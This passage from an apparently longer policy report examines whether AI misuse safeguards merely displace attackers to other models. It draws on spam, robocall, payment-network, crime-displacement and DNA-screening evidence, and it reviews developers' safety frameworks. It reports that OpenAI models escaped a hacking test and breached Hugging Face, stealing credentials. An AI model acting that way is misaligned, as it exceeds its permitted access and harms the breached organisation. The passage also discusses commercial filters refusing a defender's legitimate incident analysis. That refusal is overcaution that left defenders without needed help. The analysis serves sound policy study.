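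Spam fell immediately, and Spamhaus, which tracks spam, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. An expert quoted in Schneier's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* expected the volume to recover in about a week, once the spammers had found a new host, but it took four months. When McColo briefly got back online through another provider, its botnets started sending spam again, which suggests that the spammers had no good backup.

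Spammers therefore replaced everything they had lost, but slowly. If the volume fell by 60% and then recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about 1.2 months' worth of spam.

However, simple filters would have stopped much of that spam before it reached a reader. Reports of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their first filters had removed some of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000. An AI developer that counts refused requests could similarly overestimate what its safeguards achieve, since some of those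 requests would not have led to harm anyway.

### Illegal calls through small phone companies

Phone fraudsters often make a call appear to come from a number that isn't theirs. To make this harder, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN by the end of June 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that vouches for the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks it. The system leaves blocking to the phone companies. According to the FCC, it helps them decide which calls to block or label and helps investigators trace calls.

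The FCC gave small companies two more years to adopt call authentication because the change was harder for them, but it soon had evidence that illegal calls were coming through some of them. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (Federal Register, 2022) sets out the FCC's reasoning, which relied partly on figures from TNS, a company that analyses calls. The six largest carriers originated 11% of high-risk calls in 2019, 6% in 2020 and 4% in the first half of 2021. TNS concluded that problem calls were shifting to small networks as the large ones adopted authentication, and nobody who commented on the FCC's proposal disputed this.

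The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Suppose there were 1,000 high-risk calls in 2019, of which 110 came from the six largest carriers. If 73 of those 110 stopped and nothing else changed, the large carriers' share would fall to 4% (37 of 927) without any displacement. The call-blocking company Robokiller noted that illegal calls overall hadn't markedly declined, which makes some displacement more likely. But other carriers already originated 89% of high-risk calls in 2019, so the uneven deadlines can't have caused most of the problem.

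In December 2021, the FCC brought the deadline forward to June 30, 2022, for small companies that offer phone service only over other companies' connections. It judged that these companies were the most likely source of illegal calls and could comply more easily. Among them, 32% had already fully adopted the system, compared with 12% of the others. Small companies with their own lines kept the extra time, because investigators seldom traced illegal calls to them and they tended to know their customers. Any small company that the FCC suspected of originating illegal calls had to adopt the system within 90 days if it failed to deal with them. The FCC accepted that the new deadline would also affect some companies that had done nothing wrong.

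Robocallers kept finding gaps in the defences. The seven largest carriers originated only 2% of unwanted automated calls (robocalls) in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier, according to TNS. Two years later, TNS (2025) reported that the largest carriers were signing 84% of the calls between their networks, but that criminals were exploiting smaller carriers with older equipment. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) said that robocallers had also got around the system by using the growing number of internet phone companies with access to phone numbers. The FCC tightened the rules for those companies too.

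Another rule requires phone companies to refuse calls that come directly from a company that hasn't certified what it does about illegal calls, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Requires All Voice Providers to Implement STIR/SHAKEN* (2020) explains. A company that doesn't certify can lose its connection to other companies' customers.

### From email to texts and social media

Criminals can also change how they contact people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks people who report fraud how the fraudster contacted them. Email was the most common answer in 2023 and 2024, with phone calls second and text messages third in 2024, according to the FTC. In 2025, text messages came first. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, adds that people reported losing the most money, over $2 billion, to scams that began on social media. Among the social platforms, Facebook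 accounted for the largest losses and the messaging app WhatsApp was a distant second, according to ABC15.

Fraud.org's *New Report* on the top scams of 2025, which draws on a smaller set of complaints, also found that websites, social media and messaging apps had overtaken phone calls as the most common way for scammers to make first contact. They accounted for 48% of complaints, phone calls for 26% and email for about 8%.

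These figures can't establish that better spam filters drove fraudsters out of email. Fraudsters may have moved because people now spend more time on their phones and on social media. A single popular scam can also change the ranking. Reports of fraudsters posing as government agencies rose 40% in 2025, partly because of fake messages about unpaid road tolls, according to the FTC (2026).

Fraud losses seem to have grown across channels rather than moved from one to another, as fraudsters added new channels and kept using old ones. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020, but reported losses to all fraud also rose by nearly 430% in that time, to $15.9 billion. Excluding social media, which accounted for about $2.1 billion of the 2025 total, reported losses grew about fivefold. Only a small fraction of victims report fraud, so a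 change in who reports could also explain some of the increase.

### How often ordinary crime moves

Researchers have studied displacement more carefully in ordinary crime, where they can compare a protected place with the places around it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks or lighting. They looked for displacement in 574 instances across these evaluations and found it in 26%. In 27% they found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction from the measure.

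Two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether its results were consistent with displacement, so the 26% is the share of results they judged consistent with it, not the share of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the figures only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement if criminals go somewhere the evaluators didn't think to look, or switch to a different crime.

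The review is still good evidence that not all crime moves elsewhere. A burglar who finds a house well protected may not know of another suitable one, or may not think it worth the trouble. This is less reassuring for AI developers, because an attacker can try another company's model within minutes. The attackers in the Mexican and FortiGate cases already used two companies' models, so they had little to learn before relying more on one of them. Displacement is therefore probably more common between AI models than between streets, though nobody has measured it.

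### The banks that spammers relied on

Criminals who can easily replace most of what they use may still all depend on something that is hard to replace. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for such a bottleneck in the spam business in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and identified 45 sales programmes selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The spammers mostly worked on commission for these programmes, which ran the shops and took the payments.

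The researchers then attempted 120 orders, 76 of which got far enough to reveal which bank was collecting the money. Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

That percentage depends on the assumption that all the sites in one programme used the same bank. The researchers made this assumption because they couldn't place an order on every site, and their repeat orders nearly always confirmed it. The result applies to a large part of the spam business but not all of it, because the three kinds of goods accounted for only 38% of the addresses collected and the study left out pornography and gambling.

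The banks were a bottleneck because they were both few and hard to replace. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40% of the web domains, but a spammer could get a new domain elsewhere for under a dollar. Servers were also cheap, and thousands of companies rented them out. By contrast, few banks would knowingly serve this kind of seller, and opening a new account took days or weeks. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

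A follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), tested whether pressure on the banks worked. In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and owners of well-known brands began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks about the accounts that received the payments. *Priceless* tracked 40 sales programmes over two years, largely by placing orders, and recorded what happened after each seller's account went out of use.

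| What happened next | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller took payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller took payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers that lost an account after a complaint moved to another bank, and the share of sellers that stopped taking payments was about the same with or without complaints. On these numbers alone, the campaign mainly pushed sellers from one bank to another, but moving was expensive. Banks held back part of a risky seller's income as security, and a seller forced to leave could lose more than $1 million.

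Complaints worked much better against pirated software than against medicines. Of the 16 software sellers' accounts that drew complaints, 6 had no further successful purchase, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. For medicines the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints didn't make a seller more likely to stop. The numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support the difference. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade in pirated software, and according to another post a week later, all the programmes had closed.

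McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one manufacturer targeted every programme and complained about each new account as soon as it appeared. Any bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble. The complaints about medicines were less thorough and left more sellers with a bank that would take them.

Not all the sellers gave up, even in software. Two programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining manufacturer's products while still selling pirated copies of other manufacturers' products. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also put off real customers. One seller said that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Others disguised what they were selling. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacies' card payments carried the correct code for medicines, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one.

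Disrupting payments has also worked against services that knock websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. Park (2016) reports in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that it limited what these services could do and made accepting payments riskier for them.

### Which lessons apply to AI models

A spam filter protects the people who use it. Suppose a fraudulent email campaign would deceive 100 people, 60 of whom use the same mail provider. If that provider blocks the whole campaign, those 60 people are protected even if the spammer turns to other targets. The spammer may try harder with everyone else and deceive 50 people instead of 40, but the total still falls from 100 to 50.

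Suppose a fraudster asks a guarded AI model to write the emails and it refuses. If another model writes them equally well, the campaign still deceives 100 people, possibly including customers of the company whose model refused. The refusal prevents fraud only if the fraudster gives up or gets worse results elsewhere. If the other model's emails are less convincing and deceive 80 people, the refusal has prevented 20 cases of fraud.

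The biggest weakness in the comparison is that a spammer who moves to another network loses access to the protected inboxes, while someone who moves to another AI model can use its output against anyone. A mail provider can therefore justify its filter by its effect on its own users. An AI developer has to consider what the attacker does next, because most of the possible victims never use its model.

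The phone system is a closer match, at least for the company where a call starts. When that company turns away a fraudster, it mainly protects other companies' customers. The fraudster can then go to a careless company and call the same people. So the FCC couldn't rely on the large carriers' efforts and had to extend the requirements to the companies that fraudsters were moving to. It acted sooner against the kind of small company that investigators kept finding behind illegal calls. A government that wanted minimum safeguards for AI models could similarly start with the models that attackers use.

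The rule that lets phone companies refuse calls from careless carriers would be much harder to apply to AI. A phone company knows which network handed it a call, but someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it. A government could cut off a careless company's online AI service, as the internet providers cut off McColo, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

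Both kinds of attacker do lose something by moving, and this can matter even when another model is available. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, points out that the business of spam depends on how many messages lead to a sale. To continue the example, suppose the fraudster earns $10 from each victim and the campaign costs $600. With 100 victims, the profit is $400. The mail provider's filter cuts the number to 50, which leaves a $100 loss. A fraudster who expects this won't run the campaign, so people with no filter are spared it too. This is one way diffusion of benefits can happen.

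With the weaker AI model and its 80 victims, the campaign still makes $200. But if renting a computer and setting up that model costs another $250, the fraudster would lose $50 and have no reason to continue. The safeguard would then have prevented all 100 cases of fraud, even though an unguarded model was available. The effect disappears if the fraudster can spread the $250 over many campaigns or use another company's online service for almost nothing. It also doesn't apply to government hackers or others who aren't trying to make a profit.

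The McColo case is a useful precedent for safeguards that work only until open-weight models catch up, because four months with less spam were worth having even though the spammers recovered. But delaying a cyberattack by a month, unlike reducing spam for a month, helps only if the attacker carries out fewer attacks in total or defenders use the time to prepare.

The spam research also suggests how a developer might decide what to guard. Spammers made heavy use of both the Russian registrar and the banks, but only the banks were hard to replace. Closing spammers' accounts at the registrar would therefore have achieved little. Similarly, attackers' frequent use of Claude isn't evidence that they need it. A developer has to know how long attackers would need to find equally good help elsewhere, and what they would lose in the meantime.

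Defenders could target the banks because the sellers had to take card payments from the public, and almost all of those payments went through two card networks that could punish a bank for breaking their rules. Some criminals who use AI also need to collect money from strangers, so pressure on payments could work against them whichever model they choose. Spies and people trying to make biological weapons don't need to collect money, so defenders would have to find a different bottleneck to stop them, such as the supply of laboratory materials.

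## What developers' rules say about other developers' models

The largest AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release and which safeguards it needs. Some of these rules now cover the case where a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In that case, a company would want permission to drop its own safeguards if it thought they had become pointless, and would otherwise promise to keep them. Most companies have written rules that fall between these two positions.

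### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made it the central test in their influential paper on open-weight models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that many people who warned about these models had shown that a model could help with something harmful, but not that it helped more than a search engine or a closed model. In their method, a researcher takes one threat at a time and assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The researcher then looks for evidence of what risk open models add, and considers how easily defenders could deal with it.

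People usually make this argument for open models, but a company with a closed model can use it too. GLM-5.3 can already turn some Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a closed model that can do no more than that adds little risk, even without a filter.

The usual objection is that small additions accumulate. Let R(S) be the yearly chance of a serious attack when the set S of models is available. The marginal risk of a new model m is

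$$R(S \cup \{m\}) - R(S)$$

Each release makes S larger, so the next company starts from a riskier baseline. If n releases each add δ to the yearly chance of an attack, together they add nδ. If every company regards half a percentage point as too small to matter, twenty releases could raise that chance by ten points, and each company could still truthfully say that its own model had hardly changed the risk.

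The order of releases also matters, because models can replace or complement each other. The next table gives invented numbers for the yearly chance of an attack for two models, A and B.

| | Neither available | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model is enough for the attack | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The attack needs both models | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

In the first row, each company can say that its model adds no risk as long as the other's is available. If both reason this way before release, both release their models, the risk rises by four points, and neither company accepts responsibility for any of the increase. The second row is a simple case of composition. Company A correctly finds that its model adds no risk, but this stops being true when model B is released. A company that compares its model only with similar ones would miss this, because the model that makes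 A dangerous might be much weaker than A but less likely to refuse requests.

Defenders of marginal risk reply that a safeguard that prevents nothing still burdens users. They are right, and this doesn't conflict with the objection. A model that adds no risk can't raise the total risk, however many companies release one like it. The total rises only when companies treat a small addition as zero, or when each relies on the others to release first.

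A developer can guard against this by using two baselines. It can compare its model with what is available today to learn whether a particular refusal still prevents anything, and with what was available at some fixed date to learn how far the total risk has risen since then.

Some companies already define dangerous capabilities by comparison with the technology available at a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its first threshold for biological weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its thresholds partly by what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. Under these definitions, a model doesn't drop below the threshold just because rivals' models have become equally dangerous, so it can stay over the threshold long after its safeguards have stopped making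 a difference to attackers.

### What the companies allow themselves

OpenAI has the most direct clause about rivals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

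The third condition is the most useful because it refers to overall risk, not just OpenAI's share. It still depends on the word "meaningfully", so a series of small adjustments could each pass. The fourth does little to constrain a company if the most careless developer has almost no safeguards, because the company can then greatly reduce its own and still be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

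In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems, and the coming Astra model might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking. The changes OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern how it monitors, aligns and contains its own models, not the clause about rivals. When OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, so the clause seems to have been in force then.

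OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Under these rules, the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further measures bring the risk down. This limits how far OpenAI could use the clause about rivals, although the company itself judges what level of risk is acceptable.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

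The current version, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes protections against ordinary chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will keep filters at least as robust as its first ones of this type, and it makes no exception for when an open-weight model offers the same help. The policy has no threshold for hacking, the field with the most evidence that attackers can find substitutes, so it doesn't settle when Anthropic should relax its hacking filters.

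For the most serious risks, Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if that risk is a small share of the total.

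These are good precautions against small additions going unnoticed. They don't solve the problem in the first row of the table, because two companies can each regard the other's release as unavoidable even though both could hold back. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that they are safe, or if all its competitors have strong protections and it doesn't. It makes no such promise when a competitor is close behind with weak protections, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

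*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that admitting these limits is better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The baseline would then shift because of other companies' commitments as well as their models.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend some protections for the whole industry, because they would do little for society if only one company adopted them. Google DeepMind likewise says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protections. This gives it more discretion than OpenAI's clause, which requires a public announcement and a judgement about overall risk.

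### A rule for every developer

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with a model only if the risks from that model are acceptable, so a rival's carelessness isn't an excuse by itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and covers both open and closed models. Because a developer can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to the people who build on the model.

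The AI Act behind the code is mandatory. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most powerful models, order changes and fine their developers, including foreign companies that offer models in Europe, according to *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own breach logs*, an article by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. A regulator with these powers can try to raise the careless developer's standards, while a company acting alone can only decide whether to lower its own. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a fine may do little except make the developer more careful with its next model.

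In draft guidelines from May, the European Commission also proposed treating several AI systems as one when together they materially influence a decision about a person. The proposal is meant for products such as recruitment software, where a company might otherwise avoid the rules by dividing the work between models. It would not affect a criminal who combines models in private, but it follows the same reasoning as the second row of the table, that testing models separately can miss a risk that arises from combining them.

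### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face found that an automated AI agent had broken into part of its network over a weekend and stolen passwords and other credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly by hand, so it sent them to leading commercial models to find out what the agent had done. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

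The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face complained that the commercial safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its own systems was responsible. Its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. The breach is evidence about how public safeguards can hinder defenders, but not about how well they stop attackers, because nobody had misused a public product.

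In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and educator, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests but takes the incident as proof that open models make defence easier and so increase safety. The incident supports the narrower conclusion that blocking this kind of analysis in Claude protected very little, because GLM-5.2 could explain the attack to its victim and so could also have explained it to a criminal. This wasn't true of every request Claude's filters blocked, because open-weight models that summer were still well behind at building difficult attacks. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

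Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to cope, because it has its own AI engineers and enough computing power to run a very large model at short notice. A hospital in the same position might have had nothing to switch to. Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model that runs on their own machines, but many would need outside help to do this.

Developers could reduce this problem without removing their hacking filters. A filter that examines what the user sends will probably flag a victim's log, since the log contains the attacker's own commands. A filter that examines the model's answer can better distinguish analysis from help with an attack, because a timeline of what an intruder did is much less useful for a new attack than working code. An attacker could still learn something from a good explanation, but in this case could have got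 it from GLM-5.2 anyway.

OpenMined proposes checking the source of the request instead. If Hugging Face could have proved that the log came from its own systems and that its security team was asking, the provider might have allowed an exception for that one job. OpenMined is promoting its own technology. The proof would also have to be hard to steal, because an intruder who has already taken a company's credentials might be able to produce the same proof.

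### Access by approval

Anthropic already makes exceptions for some users in advance. In November 2026, it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had a plan for such exceptions by October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It would assess how trustworthy an applicant was and how beneficial the intended use would be, and these checks would make up for the looser filters.

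An attacker and an ordinary user can send exactly the same request, as Sun and colleagues pointed out, but approval gives the developer information that isn't in the request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want help building an attack on a piece of software, of whom 990 are testing its defences and ten are criminals. If the developer refuses everyone, it stops all ten criminals and turns away 990 honest users. If it approves 700 of the honest users and mistakenly approves one criminal, it stops nine criminals and turns away 290 honest users.

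Once an open-weight model can do the work, those nine will use it instead, and the developer will be turning away 290 people for nothing. Approval makes a safeguard less of a burden on honest users, so it's reasonable to keep the safeguard for longer, but it doesn't help stop people who switch to another model.

It also favours organisations that are large or well known. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need a powerful model as much as a bank does, but has less to show an assessor. A company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved. Earlier approval would have helped Hugging Face only if the looser filters had accepted the log, and nobody has reported testing that.

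Approved accounts are also more useful to a thief. Attackers already steal ordinary customers' keys, and a key to a less restricted model would give them help they couldn't get from the public version. Anthropic's 2024 policy accordingly required both access controls and monitoring for trusted users. The developer still needs to watch approved users for unusual behaviour, which is difficult because a security company's normal work looks a lot like an attack.

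### Protections that work whichever model an attacker uses

Some defences don't depend on any AI developer. Someone trying to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and most people would have to order it from a supplier. A supplier that screens orders can refuse a dangerous one without knowing whether the customer used Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook.

In the earlier example, a frontier model raised an attacker's chance of having a workable plan from 30% to 90%, and the laboratory work then succeeded 5% of the time. This version adds a supplier check that stops 80% of dangerous orders.

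| | No screening | Screening stops 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier model refuses and no substitute exists | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| An unguarded model gives equally good help | 4.5% | 0.9% |

Once the substitute model is available, the refusal no longer prevents attacks, but the screening still prevents four in five. The two also work well together as long as the refusal withholds something attackers can't get elsewhere.

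Existing screening software is promising but incomplete. A team led by Microsoft researchers (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025) tested whether AI could redesign harmful proteins to evade it. The software missed many of the redesigned proteins. After its makers updated it, it caught about 97% of those the researchers thought most likely to still work. The team worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins, so the test measures whether software recognises a suspicious design, not how often an attacker would succeed.

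An update like this protects against misuse of every AI model, which no single developer's filter can do. But it helps only at suppliers that use the software, and in 2025 no US law required all of them to screen. An attacker can therefore look for a careless supplier, just as one can look for a careless AI company. Attackers can also use a version of decomposition, splitting a project into orders from different suppliers. In a test reported in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. No supplier could see the whole project from its own order, so screening would be stronger if suppliers compared suspicious orders, much as AI companies benefit from sharing warnings about attackers.

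DNA suppliers are a more promising bottleneck than AI models because customers can't download an unlimited supply of DNA. Each new attempt requires another order, which gives someone another chance to notice. Suppliers are somewhat like the few banks that spammers relied on, though machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could weaken this bottleneck.

In computer security, the closest equivalent is fixing flaws before attackers reach them. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses the intruder used to get in, which blocks that route for every attacker and every model. The FortiGate attacker also failed repeatedly against updated software, whichever model had made the plan.

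Many organisations are slow to make such repairs. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls and similar devices that connect a company to the internet over the year. The median repair took 32 days. A capable model can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, while each organisation has to test and install the fix without interrupting its work.

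OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls defenders' temporary head start a "defender's window". OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers and the companies that host or use their models to secure their systems, and to pay more attention to old problems such as weak access controls and neglected maintenance. These proposals are sensible, and OpenAI also sells the kind of models defenders would use. They would especially protect people who rely on the organizations with the least approved access, such as small hospitals and local governments, which can't use a powerful model unless somebody is there to install the fixes it suggests.
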